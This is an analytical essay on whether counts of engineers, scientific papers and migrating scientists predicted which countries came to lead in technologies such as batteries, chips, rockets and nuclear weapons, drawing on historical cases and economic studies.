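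Teller also assumed that strong science would lead to strong technology. He later said in the National Security Archive's *Interview with Edward Teller* that Soviet technical people were good, "although perhaps not on the same level as their science", and that the United States had done better than anyone in technical matters. He also admitted that Sputnik had surprised him, even though he had been warning about Soviet science for months. His forecast was wrong about the best scientists, and his theory had not led him to expect that the Soviet Union would be first in space.

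### The 600,000 Chinese engineers

In 2005, American magazines and politicians made a similar claim, that China was graduating 600,000 engineers a year and India 350,000, while the United States was graduating only 70,000. The US National Academies used these numbers in an early version of *Rising Above the Gathering Storm* (2005). The report helped persuade Congress to pass the America COMPETES Act of 2007, which authorised more money for research and science teaching.

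In *Framing the Engineering Outsourcing Debate* (2005), Gereffi, Wadhwa and colleagues at Duke University checked the numbers. They found that the Chinese figure included people with two- or three-year diplomas, and that some Chinese provinces defined "engineer" loosely enough to include technicians and perhaps mechanics. The American figure covered only bachelor's degrees in engineering and left out computer science. The team then counted graduates in engineering, computer science and information technology in all three countries.

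| Annual graduates | China | India | United States | Chinese graduates per American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The popular claim | 600,000 | 350,000 | 70,000 | 8.6 |
| Recount for 2004, bachelor's degrees | 351,537 | 112,000 | 137,437 | 2.6 |
| Recount for 2004, with shorter courses | 644,106 | 215,000 | 222,335 | 2.9 |

As in the 1950s, the Chinese lead was real but much smaller than claimed, because the two countries' figures counted different groups of people. The United States was still training more engineers per capita than China. The quality of Chinese engineers was also in doubt. *The Emerging Global Labor Market* (McKinsey Global Institute, 2005) estimated from interviews with recruiters that only about 10% of them were suitable for jobs in multinational companies.

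The recount was right about 2004, but the alarm better predicted how the numbers would change. China now awards well over a million bachelor's degrees a year in engineering and computing, far more than even the inflated figure of 600,000, while the United States awards roughly a quarter of a million. Doctorates also grew faster in China. *China is Fast Outpacing U.S. STEM PhD Growth* (Zwetsloot et al., 2021) found that American universities awarded about twice as many science and engineering doctorates as Chinese ones in 2000. China moved ahead in 2007, and by 2019 it was awarding about 49,000 a year to America's 34,000. The paper projected about 77,000 to 40,000 by 2025. In 2005 the growth rate was more informative than the disputed total, and the recount did not contradict it.

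China also came to dominate the production of solar panels, batteries and electric cars, though not of the most advanced chips or jet engines. This partly supports the alarm, if leadership means production. But the alarm was also about India, which by the mid-2010s was also graduating several times as many engineers as the United States and did not come to dominate any of those industries. Factories, investment and government policy probably explain more of the difference between the two countries than the number of engineers does, although China could hardly have staffed its factories without its engineers.

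### Engineers and economic growth

Two statistical studies find that engineers matter over longer periods. Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny (1991), in *The Allocation of Talent*, started from the idea that an economy grows faster when its ablest people make things than when they compete over existing wealth. They used the shares of university students in engineering and law in 1970 as proxies for these two activities. They then compared the shares with growth in income per head from 1970 to 1985 in 91 countries, allowing for differences such as initial income.

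Countries with a larger share of students in engineering grew faster, and those with a larger share in law grew more slowly. An extra ten percentage points in engineering went with annual growth about half a percentage point higher. Measuring enrolment at the start of the period avoids the timing problem in some of the test-score studies, but it does not prove that the engineers caused the growth. Students in a country with expanding factories may choose engineering because they expect to find jobs. The data also excluded the Soviet Union, which would have been the hardest test of the idea because it had one of the world's largest engineering workforces and slowing growth.

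In *Engineering Growth*, Maloney and Valencia Caicedo (2022) collected the number of engineers per head in countries and states across the Americas around 1900, and in US counties in 1880, and compared them with incomes today. Across counties, one standard deviation more engineers in 1880 was associated with about 16% higher income today, after controlling for literacy and for other professionals such as lawyers and doctors. Some countries with similar incomes in 1900 had tenfold differences in engineers, and their incomes later diverged.

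Prosperous places may simply have attracted engineers, so Maloney and Valencia Caicedo tested the link between engineers and income using the land-grant colleges that followed the 1862 act, which taught engineering. If the government placed these colleges for reasons unrelated to local prospects, counties near them had extra engineers for a reason other than their own wealth, and any extra income today is more likely to be an effect of those engineers. The link survived this test. The assumption about location is the weak point, because states may have put colleges in promising places. A college can also enrich its area in other ways, such as through farming research or by training teachers.

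Both studies suggest that engineers help an economy adopt and use new technology. Neither measures which country had a technology first or had the best version. The county results are especially hard to apply to rival countries, because an American county can buy machines, borrow money and hire people from anywhere in the United States, whereas the Soviet Union had to build much of its advanced technology with its own engineers and factories.

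## Do publication counts run ahead of technological leadership?

Counts of scientific papers measure finished research rather than the number of graduates who might do it. Each paper also carries a date, a subject and its authors' addresses, so an analyst can track one technology in one country year by year. If papers on a technology appear well before the products do, they should be an earlier and more specific sign of which country will lead than headcounts of engineers.

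### How the counting method changes the ranking

The simplest method is to count every paper. Pincock's *US leading world science* reports that David King, the British government's chief scientific adviser, found 1.265 million American publications for 1997 to 2001, more than three times the 342,000 from second-placed Britain. But *The Emergence of China as a Leading Nation in Science* (2009) shows that the 15 countries that made up the European Union until 2004 together passed the United States in 1994 and were publishing 15% more by 2004.

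Counting only influential papers changes the ranking. Analysts usually judge a paper's influence by its citations, meaning how often later papers refer to it. In King's data, the EU countries had about 37% of all papers and the United States 35%. Among the most-cited 1% of papers, the United States had about 63% and the EU 37%.

Those last two shares add up to 100% without counting Japan, because King gave every country full credit for a joint paper. *ASPI's two-decade Critical Technology Tracker* (Wong Leung, Robin and Cave, 2024) divides the credit instead. Each author of a five-author paper gets 20%, and an author who lists two institutions splits that share between them. Dividing credit can reverse a ranking. Suppose country A publishes 100 papers without foreign co-authors, while country B publishes 120, including 60 on which foreigners make up half the authors. B leads by 120 to 100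 under full credit, but A leads by 100 to 90 when credit is divided.

Which country leads in publications also depends on the years counted. In 2003, American researchers published 35 times as many highly cited papers on advanced chips as Chinese researchers. China passed the United States in annual output in about 2021, but the American total since 2003 is still larger. Wong Leung and colleagues project that it will stay larger beyond 2030. A forecaster would back China if they thought recent work mattered most, or the United States if they thought expertise built up over decades.

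### Yuasa's eighty-year cycle

Mintomo Yuasa, a Japanese historian of science, tried to forecast scientific leadership before citation databases existed. In *Center of Scientific Activity* (1962), Yuasa used a chronology of discoveries and called a country the world centre of science while it produced more than a quarter of them. By this rule the centre was Italy from 1540 to 1610, England from 1660 to 1730, France from 1770 to 1830, Germany from 1810 to 1920 and the United States from 1920. The four completed periods lasted just under 80 years on average, so Yuasa expected American leadership to end around 2000.

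It did not end then. The United States still had about 30% of the world's papers in the early 2000s, according to *The Emergence of China as a Leading Nation in Science*. Its share fell below a quarter about five to fifteen years later, depending on how one credits joint papers, and China's share rose above a quarter in the early 2020s. If papers are a fair substitute for discoveries, the forecast was respectable for one made forty years ahead. It looks worse when judged by Nobel Prizes, since Americans kept winning about half of the science prizes after 2000.

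The theory also gives little reason to expect that date. The completed periods lasted between 60 and 110 years, so the same reasoning would fit an American decline at any time from 1980 to 2030. With only four cases, the average of 80 years could easily be a coincidence.

In 2008, the historian Rogers Hollingsworth and colleagues predicted that American dominance would give way to good science centres in many countries (Mattmiller, 2008). Yuasa's picture of a single successor has held up better so far, at least in the fields that governments consider strategic, where China now leads in nearly all. But the American decline was more gradual than a handover. *Scaling Scientometrics* (2021) calculates that the geographic centre of the world's research output moved west until 1945 and has moved back towards Europe since.

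Yuasa's dates also raise doubts about whether science leads industry. American industrial output passed Britain's in 1894, when Germany was still the centre of science, and the United States became the centre only 26 years later. *On Digital Currency and the Transfer of World Wealth and Technology Centers* (2020) argues from this that wealth usually comes first and pays for the science. A forecaster in 1890 who looked at discoveries would have wrongly picked Germany as the next industrial leader.

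### The case that papers come first

The best-known attempt to use papers as an early warning is the Critical Technology Tracker of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank part-funded by governments. For each technology, ASPI ranks countries by their share, over five years, of the papers that were among the 10% most cited in the year they were published. China led in 37 of 44 technologies in the first edition (ASPI, 2023). The data now run from 2005 to 2025 and include more than nine million papers (The Strategist, *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker*, 2025). In the 2026 update, China leads in 69 of 74 technologies for 2021 to 2025 (The Strategist, *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker*). For 2003 to 2007, the United States led in 60 of the 64 technologies covered for that period.

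ASPI argues that highly cited research leads to more patents and shows where a government is concentrating its effort. It therefore treats a lead in these rankings as a sign of a likely later lead in capability, not as a measure of who has the best technology today. Batteries and mobile networks both fit this argument. The table combines paper shares from Wong Leung and colleagues with approximate production figures, most of them from industry estimates.

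| Period | Highly cited battery papers | Largest maker of lithium-ion cells | Highly cited papers on radio communication | Largest seller of mobile network equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | US 30%, China 10% | Japan | US just under 50% | Sweden (Ericsson) |
| 2013–15 | China passes the US in 2013 | South Korea, then China from about 2015 | China passes the US in 2014 or 2015 | Sweden (Ericsson) |
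| 2017 | China ahead | China, with over half | China ahead | China (Huawei), narrowly |
| 2022–23 | China 75%, US 5% | China, with 77% | China 30%, US 5% | China (Huawei) |

In both cases China led in papers two or three years before it led in production. It is less clear whether the research led to the production. Wong Leung and colleagues trace the battery industry to the Chinese government's decision, more than twenty years ago, to try to lead the world in electric vehicles. The state reportedly spent $29 billion on subsidies and tax breaks between 2009 and 2022, and in 2007 it made Wan Gang, an engineer who had worked at Audi, minister of science and technology. The same policy could have raised both papers and production, with papers rising first because a laboratory takes less time to set up than an industry.

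The mobile network example is even weaker evidence that publishing causes technological leadership. Huawei ranked only 58th among the world's institutions for highly cited papers on radio communication from 2019 to 2023, and it did not appear in the 2003 to 2007 ranking. Chinese universities wrote most of the papers, and Huawei published little of the work that helped it win the market.

### Solar cells, jet engines and chips

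In solar power, China led in production before it overtook the United States in research, which is the reverse of the order the theory requires. The "remarkable correlation" that Wong Leung and colleagues describe between papers and manufacturing is therefore not another success for the tracker, though it looks like one. China made only 1% or 2% of the world's solar cells in 2003, became the largest producer in 2007 or 2008, and made about half of them by 2010. It passed the United States in highly cited papers in 2014, at least six years after taking the lead in production. Chinese firms could buy production lines from Germany and the United States, so they didn't need to lead in research first. This agrees with the earlier evidence that a country's technology predicts its future science better than its science predicts its future technology.

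China has long led in papers on advanced aircraft engines without catching up in the technology. It passed the United States in 2011 and published about 70% of the highly cited papers in 2023, and all ten leading institutions are now Chinese. Yet when China's C919 airliner entered service in 2023, it used engines from a French-American joint venture. An engine maker has to learn how to cast turbine blades that survive extreme heat, then run engines for thousands of hours to prove that they are safe. Little of that knowledge appears in journals. The count is also small, with as few as 13 highly cited papers in one year, so a few papers could have changed the early rankings.

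A country can strengthen its position in a technology while its share of papers falls, as the Netherlands and Taiwan did in chips. The Netherlands dropped from second place in highly cited papers on advanced chips in 2003 to 2007 to 20th in 2019 to 2023. Over the same years, the Dutch company ASML became the only manufacturer of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Taiwan fell from third to seventh and now makes about 90% of the most advanced chips. Both countries ranked high in papers before they became dominant, which could mean that paper counts predict leadership with a lag of ten years or more. But the United States ranked first in that period and lost its lead in making the most advanced chips.

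ASPI's *AUKUS relevant technologies* (2023) acknowledges that a country may lead in papers because it is investing heavily to catch up. That is a sensible explanation for jet engines, but if a lead in papers can mean that a country is either ahead or behind, a forecaster needs other information to tell which, and the forecast may depend mostly on that information. One possible guide comes from Wang Yanbo, a science-policy researcher at the University of Hong Kong, who says in e-mc2.gr's *China leads research in 90% of crucial technologies* that China is more likely to lead research in new technologies than in established ones such as chips, where other countries are ahead.

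### The European paradox

In 1995 the European Commission said that European science was excellent but that European companies were poor at turning it into products, especially in electronics and computing. People called this the European paradox. If the paradox was real, it is strong evidence against paper counts as an indicator of technological leadership, because the region with the most papers was losing ground in the technologies that mattered most.

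The economists Giovanni Dosi, Patrick Llerena and Mauro Sylos Labini argued in 2006 that there was no paradox. Europe published the most papers mainly because it had more people, and it was well behind the United States in the most-cited ones. European firms also spent less on research and were weak in the new electronic industries. On this view, Europe's science and industry were both behind, and better links between universities and companies would not have solved the problem.

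The critique seems right about the data, and it supports using highly cited papers rather than total counts as a predictor. The 63% to 37% American lead in the top 1% of papers correctly indicated the leader in computing and the internet, whereas the total favored Europe. But the United States already led in those industries, so predicting that the current leader would stay ahead would have worked just as well.

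### Secrecy and inflated citations

Governments and companies hide some of their best research, and are most likely to do so when it becomes valuable. American physicists began withholding papers on nuclear fission in about 1940 because of its military value, and leading AI companies now publish less about how they build their models. A falling publication count can therefore mean that a country has stopped doing research or that its research has become too important to share. Wong Leung and colleagues suggest that some American work on sensitive technologies moved into classified or commercial laboratories after an early peak in publications. This might explain part of the American decline in jet engine papers, but nobody outside those laboratories can say how much.

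Citations can also exaggerate a country's influence. Researchers tend to cite colleagues they know and work from their own country, so a country that publishes many more papers will also cite its own earlier work much more. In *Paper Tiger?* (2024), Shumin Qiu, Claudia Steinwender and Pierre Azoulay compared how often scientists cite their compatriots with the rate expected from each country's size. China had the largest home bias of any major country. After correcting for it, they ranked China fourth in citations, behind the United States, Britain and Germany.

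Home bias probably doesn't account for China's lead in batteries, where it had 15 times the American share in 2023. It could matter much more where the gap is small. From 2019 to 2023, China led the United States in advanced chip papers by only 24.4% to 22.5%, and a modest correction for it would have reversed the order.

### Do papers add anything to the budget?

Research costs money, so a country's share of papers may mostly reflect what it spends. Shelton, Fadel and Foland (2015), in *Causal Connections between Scientometric Indicators*, examined this with a method called a Granger test. The test asks whether past values of one series, x, improve a prediction of another, y, that already uses y's own past:

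yₜ = a₁yₜ₋₁ + … + aₖyₜ₋ₖ + b₁xₜ₋₁ + … + bₖxₜ₋ₖ + error

Here y could be the number of papers a country publishes in year t, x its research spending and k the number of past years included. If the terms with b significantly improve the prediction, researchers say that x "Granger-causes" y. This means x gives early information about y, but it does not prove that x causes y, because a third factor could drive both.

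American research spending helped to predict the number of papers between 1983 and 2012, most clearly when the test included two past years of data. Papers did not help to predict spending. The result was weaker for the EU, appeared in Japan only with five or more past years, and did not appear for the Netherlands or Turkey. Shelton and colleagues also argued that Europe overtook the United States in papers in the 1990s because American research money had shifted from government to industry, which produces fewer papers for the same money.

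They then looked at which statistics were associated with the value of high-technology manufacturing across about 40 countries in 2009. The figures below show how much of the variation between countries each one explained by itself.

| National statistic | Variation in high-technology manufacturing explained |
|---|---|
| Business spending on research | 84.5% |
| Total spending on research | 79.8% |
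| Scientific papers | 71.0% |
| Number of researchers | 61.4% |
| Size of the economy | 56.9% |
| Population | 34.3% |

Papers did better than the number of researchers, which was barely more informative than the size of the economy. But once Shelton and colleagues included business spending, nothing else in their data, including papers, added a significant amount. The figures cover a single year, so they can't show which came first. In the Granger tests, papers helped to predict later manufacturing in only a couple of countries, about as many as chance alone might produce. Patent applications did so in ten countries and in the EU as a whole.

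Business spending on research helped to predict later manufacturing in South Korea, Hungary and Romania, but in China, Canada, Germany and Russia manufacturing helped to predict later spending. In Finland each helped to predict the other. Chance would produce about three positive results in 30 tests, and there were nine, so some are probably real, though it is hard to know which. If the Chinese result is real, Chinese manufacturers were paying for research, and the papers that followed were partly a result of industrial success.

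Papers still have an advantage over budgets because they show which fields the money goes to. A forecaster looking at China's total research spending in 2010 could have seen that the country was becoming stronger, but not that it was concentrating more on batteries than on vaccines. Governments also rarely publish spending by technology in a form that can be compared across countries. It may therefore be best to use papers to identify the fields a country has chosen, and spending to estimate how much effort it is putting into them.

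### Which lags and which technologies

A simple test is to treat the paper rankings as forecasts for the five technologies discussed above and compare them with a baseline forecast that the current leader in production stays ahead. The leader here is the largest producer, except in engines and chips, where it is the maker of the most advanced versions.

| Technology | Leader in papers, 2003–07 | Leader in papers, 2015 | Leader in production, 2003 | Leader in production, 2015 | Leader in production, 2023 |
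|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batteries | US | China | Japan | China | China |
| Mobile networks | US | China | Sweden | Sweden | China |
| Solar cells | US | China | Japan | China | China |
| Aircraft engines | US | China | US | US | US |
| Advanced chips | US | US | US | US | Taiwan |

Over the longer period, publication counts and the baseline each predicted the right leader only in aircraft engines. From 2015 to 2023, each was right for three of the five technologies. Publication counts correctly predicted that China would lead in mobile networks but wrongly predicted that it would lead in engines, while the baseline was wrong about mobile networks and right about engines. Five technologies chosen because they are well documented can't answer the question conclusively, but in this sample publication counts did not predict leadership better than the baseline over either period.

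Publication counts were a useful indicator of leadership in batteries and mobile networks, where leadership followed about two or three years later. In both industries the technology was changing quickly, so older firms had less of an advantage, and China had a large home market and many factories. India also has many highly cited papers, and ranked in the top five for 45 of 64 technologies in 2019 to 2023, but has not had comparable success in manufacturing. The relation was weakest in engines and advanced chips, which depend on unpublished know-how and a few specialised suppliers. A lead in papers was not enough to identify the technological leader in either field, even though the lead in engines had lasted more than ten years.

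## Does leadership follow migrating scientists, or do they follow it?

A country's publication record still includes papers by scientists who have since left. Migration can quickly change a country's supply of experienced people, but it is the hardest talent indicator to interpret. New arrivals may help a country take the lead, but scientists also prefer to move to countries that already have the best laboratories, salaries and colleagues. The leading country has the most arrivals in both cases.

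Comparisons of places within one country have not settled whether educated immigrants make a place more inventive or move to places that already are. *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) cites a comparison of American states which suggested that they led natives to patent more, and a comparison of cities which found no significant effect. Forced migrations are more informative because politics determined who left and when, although the refugees often had some choice about where to go.

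### Chemists who fled Nazi Germany

In April 1933 the Nazi government ordered the dismissal of Jewish civil servants, including professors. By 1941, German and Austrian universities had dismissed 93 of their 535 academic chemists, and 26 of these later worked in the United States. Moser and colleagues looked at patents by American inventors in 60 technology classes in which the émigrés had also patented. They compared these with 106 classes in which only other German chemists had. The method is called difference-in-differences:

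effect = (émigré fields after 1933 − émigré fields before) − (other fields after 1933 − other fields before)

If patents rose by 50 a year in the émigré fields and by 30 in the others, the estimated effect would be 20 patents a year. Subtracting the 30 removes any growth that both groups of fields shared.

American patenting rose by 31% more in the émigré fields. The émigrés might have picked fields that were about to grow anyway, so Moser and colleagues also made an estimate based on the fields in which all the dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, when nobody could have been planning an American career. This gave an increase of 71%. They think the first figure was lower because anti-Semitism kept émigrés out of some of the most promising areas. The chemical company Du Pont, for example, turned down Carl Neuberg, a founder of modern biochemistry. The size of the effect is also uncertain,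 because the two figures are far apart and the estimate shrank when the calculation allowed for each field's earlier trend.

Most of the gain came from Americans who were new to these fields, while inventors already working in them did not become more productive. People who had patented jointly with the émigrés became especially active after 1940 and continued through the 1950s. The arrivals were thus an early sign of where American chemistry would grow roughly seven to twenty years later. The whole increase cannot be credited to these 26 people, because they were the most prominent members of a much larger migration that included about 2,400 academics.

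It is less clear that the émigrés made the United States the leader in chemistry. From 1901 to 1932, chemists working in Germany won 14 Nobel Prizes in the subject and those working in the United States won two. From 1946 to 1960, those in the United States won nine and those in Germany won three. But none of the nine winners in the United States had fled Nazi Germany, and some had done their prizewinning work before the refugees arrived. Britain took in 26 of the dismissed chemists, the same number as the United States and far more for its size, so counting arrivals would not have distinguished the two countries.

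### What German universities lost

The dismissals also let researchers measure what happens to the places scientists leave. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compared German and Austrian science departments that lost staff with departments that lost buildings to Allied bombing. Losing 10% of the staff reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how much departments normally differ), and output stayed lower in the long run. Losing 10% of the buildings reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and departments recovered.

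The scientists who remained did not become less productive when their colleagues left. According to Moser and colleagues, who cite Waldinger's related papers, departments declined because they hired weaker people afterwards. This suggests that an expulsion can damage a country for decades even if the remaining staff seem to work normally. The comparison with buildings may not apply as well today, because much research now depends on equipment far more expensive than anything in a 1930s laboratory.

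### Soviet mathematicians after 1991

The collapse of the Soviet Union led to another sudden migration, but with a different result. Soviet and American mathematicians had worked in near isolation from each other and specialised in different fields. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers for every American one on integral equations, but only 0.06 in statistics. Borjas and Doran used this difference in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* to compare Americans whose fields the newcomers entered with Americans in other fields.

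Of 12,224 active Soviet mathematicians, 1,051 emigrated, 336 of them to the United States. Those 336 published an average of 27 papers each between 1992 and 2008, compared with about seven for established American mathematicians. Their doctoral students also published more than other students at the same universities.

But the Americans in competing fields published less. Borjas and Doran used earlier careers to predict how many papers established American mathematicians would have written without the migration.

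| Papers per year, 1992–1999 | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Americans whose work overlapped most with Soviet work | 5,062 | 4,015 |
| All established Americans | 9,482 | 8,875 |
| Soviet émigrés in the United States | – | 371 |
| Total | 9,482 | 9,245 |

Neither the small fall in the total nor the small rise calculated over a longer period is statistically significant. The United States gained 336 excellent mathematicians with no clear increase in its mathematical output. A shortage of jobs probably explains much of this, because full-time posts in departments that award doctorates grew only from 6,008 in 1990–91 to 6,147 four years later. Many younger Americans moved to less productive universities or stopped publishing, and some may have gone to work in finance.

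This is consistent with the results for chemistry. Researchers already in the field did not become more productive in either case, but new inventors could enter chemistry, whereas new mathematicians had to compete for a nearly fixed number of university posts. Arrivals are therefore a better sign of future growth if the country is also creating jobs and laboratories for them.

The Soviet case also shows how a headcount can understate a loss. The emigrants were about 9% of Soviet mathematicians, but their papers received about 30% of the citations to Soviet mathematics from 1978 to 1991, based on averages that Borjas and Doran report. Emigration may have made their earlier papers better known in the West, so the true loss was probably somewhat smaller.

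### German rocket and aircraft specialists after 1945

At the end of the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union both took specialists from Germany, so we can compare how they used them. *Physicists as reparations*, in Physics Today, describes how American officials wanted to use German expertise and, increasingly, to keep it from the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union took more people. Mick's *Serving Two Dictators* puts the number at about 3,000 between 1945 and 1947, and says that soldiers put some 2,300 of them on trains with their families in a single night in October 1946. Only a minority had university degrees.

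| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists moved | About 1,600 by the late 1950s | About 3,000 by 1947 |
| How most of them came | By contract, often followed by citizenship | By deportation |
| How long they stayed | Usually for good | Almost all had left by 1953 |
| Main work in rocketry | Designing and building new rockets | Reconstructing the V-2 and proposing designs |
| Rockets that drew most on their work | Redstone, Jupiter, Saturn | R-1, R-2 |

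The American group included Wernher von Braun and about 120 colleagues who had developed the V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile. Although the United States had the best team, it did not at first have the stronger programme. Mick argues that in 1946 Helmut Gröttrup, who led the German rocket engineers working for the Soviet Union, had better working conditions than von Braun and more influence over the research. The Soviet government was already spending heavily on rockets, while the United States had no clear plan for von Braun's group.

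Their positions reversed after the deportation. RussianSpaceWeb reports that the Soviet authorities kept Gröttrup's team on the island of Gorodomlya, away from the institute's main rocket work. The Germans could propose designs but not build them. They came to believe that useful work would only lengthen their stay, and according to Mick, many leading specialists refused new responsibilities after 1949. Von Braun's team eventually had the authority and money to build its own designs, and its rockets launched the first American satellite in 1958 and carried astronauts to the Moon.

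Historians and intelligence analysts have disagreed about how much the Soviet missile programme owed to the Germans. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Early History of the Soviet Missile Program (1945-1953)* says that captured people and equipment quickly gave the Soviet Union the nucleus of its programme. That seems right for the first few years. In occupied Germany, Gröttrup's staff produced a full set of V-2 drawings and restarted production, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Rest of the Rocket Scientists*. Soviet engineers then copied the missile as the R-1. According to War on the Rocks, the R-1 was already obsolete as a weapon when they perfected it in 1950, but copying the V-2 was critical training and required a great deal of German help.

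The Germans probably contributed much less to the R-7, the missile that launched Sputnik in 1957. Almost all of them had gone home by 1953 and the last few by 1955 (National Security Archive, 2020). A forecaster who counted German specialists in 1947 would have favored the Soviet Union and been right about the first satellite, though the Germans were mostly not the reason for that success. Judging the quality of the rocket team instead would have favored the United States, which went on to land people on the Moon.

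In aviation, some of what the United States gained from German research came from documents rather than people. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Project Paperclip* reports that the United States held almost every leading German aircraft engineer in May 1945, and that American officers also flew research papers and equipment out of the institute at Völkenrode. Engineers at Boeing and North American Aviation used German data on swept wings to redesign the B-47 bomber and the F-86 fighter, and did not need to wait for the German engineers to emigrate. Robert Jones, an American, had already worked out the advantages of swept wings independently.

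The Soviet Union got one of its most lasting benefits from engine designers under Ferdinand Brandner, an Austrian. They worked on the turboprop that became the NK-12, which still powers the Tu-95 bomber. Brandner later led the development of a jet engine for an Egyptian fighter, but Egypt cancelled the aircraft in 1969 before it entered service. Kurt Tank, one of Germany's best wartime aircraft designers, took a team to Argentina and later worked in India. Argentina never mass-produced his jet fighter, and India built fewer than 150 of another that was too underpowered to perform as planned. Brandner and Tank had the skill to design advanced aircraft or engines, but Egypt, Argentina and India lacked the suppliers, money and experienced factories that the superpowers had.

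### Qian Xuesen and Chinese missiles

Qian Xuesen moved from the United States to China, then a much weaker country, and helped change what it could build. Born in China in 1911, he took a doctorate at the California Institute of Technology and helped found its Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In 1950, American officials accused him of having been a communist and revoked his security clearance. They then prevented him from leaving the country for five years. He returned to China in 1955 and became the first head of its missile research academy the following year.

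China fired a missile with a nuclear warhead in 1966 and launched its first satellite in 1970. Qian planned the programme, trained its engineers and persuaded the government that China could build missiles. But the Soviet Union supplied missiles, drawings and advisers until 1960, and China's first ballistic missile was a copy of the Soviet R-2. Many of Qian's senior colleagues had also trained abroad. In 1999, the government honoured 23 scientists for their work on nuclear weapons, missiles and satellites, and 21 of them had studied or worked overseas.

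About 5,000 Chinese students and scholars were in the United States in 1949, and only around a fifth or a quarter returned to mainland China in the following years. A forecaster using these migration totals would have seen a poor country losing most of its best-trained people. But a few dozen well-placed returnees mattered more than the thousands who stayed away, at least for a military programme that the state was determined to fund. They enabled China to build missiles but not to lead in missile technology, and the United States did not lose its own position when Qian left.

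### Morris Chang and Taiwanese chips

Morris Chang, the chip industry's best-known returning engineer, had never lived in Taiwan before its government recruited him in 1985 to lead its industrial research institute. He was born in mainland China in 1931, moved to the United States at 18, and spent 25 years at Texas Instruments, where he eventually ran the worldwide semiconductor business. In 1987, at 55, he founded TSMC, which makes chips to other companies' designs.

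Chang would have counted as a single arrival in the 1985 migration figures. Only a small minority of the students who left Taiwan in the 1960s and 1970s had come back by then, which suggested a serious brain drain. TSMC also needed more than Chang's experience. The government provided nearly half of its initial capital, the Dutch company Philips contributed money and technology, and Taiwan had been training chip engineers since it licensed a process from the American company RCA in 1976.

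TSMC did not overtake Intel in making the most advanced chips until the late 2010s, more than thirty years after Chang arrived. Engineers began returning from the United States in large numbers in the late 1980s and 1990s, as the industry grew and offered them good jobs. Chang moved before Taiwan succeeded, but many of the later returns were partly a result of that success. Those returns would have been much easier to see in national statistics than Chang's move.

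Qian and Chang are also famous because their projects succeeded. Many countries, including Argentina and Egypt, have recruited talented foreigners or returning emigrants without gaining a leading industry. A forecaster who treated every such move as an early sign of leadership would have raised many false alarms.

### How many American-trained scientists leave

Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave*, traced people who earned science and engineering doctorates from American universities between 1980 and 2019. They matched about 800,000 dissertations to later papers and used the addresses on those papers to see where graduates worked. About 10% had left the United States within five years of graduating and 25% within 15 years. The 15-year rate was almost a third in quantum science and less than a fifth in biotechnology.

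Shvadron and colleagues also looked at who used the graduates' research, measured by which countries' companies and universities cited it in patents.

| Share of patent citations to emigrants' research | Research published before leaving | Research published after leaving |
|---|---|---|
| From the United States | 70% | 50% |
| From the destination country | 2% | 10% |

When a scientist moved abroad, the destination country used the research more, but the United States still used it five times as much as the destination did. After the scientists left, American patent holders cited their work at about the same rate as foreign research in general. This suggests that large American companies can benefit from good science wherever it is done. A forecaster who assumed that each emigrant took a full share of the technological benefit abroad would greatly overstate the shift.

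However, patent citations don't capture some of the knowledge a migrant can take with them, such as how to run a factory or which designs have failed. The study also covered only graduates who continued to publish, so it would probably have missed someone like Chang, whose value to Taiwan came from managing chip production rather than writing papers.

Gross flows, which count departures or arrivals but not both, are especially misleading. In recent decades, foreigners have earned a little over 40% of American doctorates in these fields. Suppose 42 of 100 graduates came from abroad and 25 of the 100 have left after 15 years. Counting only departures shows a loss of 25 scientists, but the United States has 17 more than if no foreigners had come and no graduates had left. Gross flows can also exaggerate a rival's gain. About half of the 2015 to 2019 graduates who left within five years went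 to Asia, and about 40% of those who moved to East and South Asia went to China. Those who went to China were only about 2% of all graduates from those years.

### Early and late signals

The overall rate at which graduates left the United States was fairly stable for decades, so it could not have predicted the large changes in technological leadership over the same period. Their destinations were more informative. In the 1990s, South Korea and Taiwan were the most common destinations in Asia, largely because semiconductor scientists moved there. South Korean companies were already taking the lead in memory chips, so the moves there mainly confirmed the country's rise. Taiwan would not lead in the most advanced chips for another twenty years or more, so the moves there were an early signal. A forecaster in 1995 could not have distinguished the two cases from migration figures alone.

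China became the most common destination for migrating scientists in the mid-2000s, only a few years before it became the largest producer of solar cells but about ten years before it led in batteries and mobile network equipment. Its growing economy was attracting scientists and paying for factories at the same time, so this order of events does not prove that returning scientists produced the later success.

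Migration seems most useful as an early signal of leadership when a few people bring knowledge that a country lacks and take jobs with the authority and money to use it. Qian's appointment in 1956 and Chang's in 1985 met those conditions, as did von Braun's once the American government decided to build large rockets. A forecaster would have needed to know who had moved and what post and budget they had received. Large flows into a country that already leads, such as foreign students going to American universities, are more likely to reflect its lead, though they may also help preserve it.

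## Did talent predict who would build nuclear weapons, and when?

Nuclear weapons should be a favourable case for talent indicators. The first bombs depended on physics that was only a few years old and that few people understood. The outcome is also easy to date by a country's first test. The United States tested the first bomb in July 1945. American forecasters had to judge whether Germany would build one before the United States did, and then how soon the Soviet Union would follow.

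### The fear of a German bomb

*The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton, 2013), a history of American atomic intelligence, attributes much of the fear of Germany to the reputation of its scientists. Germany had won more Nobel Prizes in science than any other country. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, in 1938. Werner Heisenberg, a founder of quantum mechanics, had turned down several American jobs in 1939 and returned to Germany. Many leaders of the American project had studied in Germany and thought German physicists were at least as good as they were.

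American scientists estimated the German lead at six months to three years. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who led the early American work, warned that Germany might be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before American bombs would be ready. Some of Compton's colleagues in Chicago were so sure of a radioactive attack on Christmas Day 1942 that they sent their families to the country.

The scientists also had evidence about materials. Germany controlled uranium mines in Czechoslovakia, ore stored in Belgium, and a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, which can be used to run a reactor. All this evidence concerned what Germany could do. The Americans did not know how much the German government was spending, and a report that a German reactor was already working was false.

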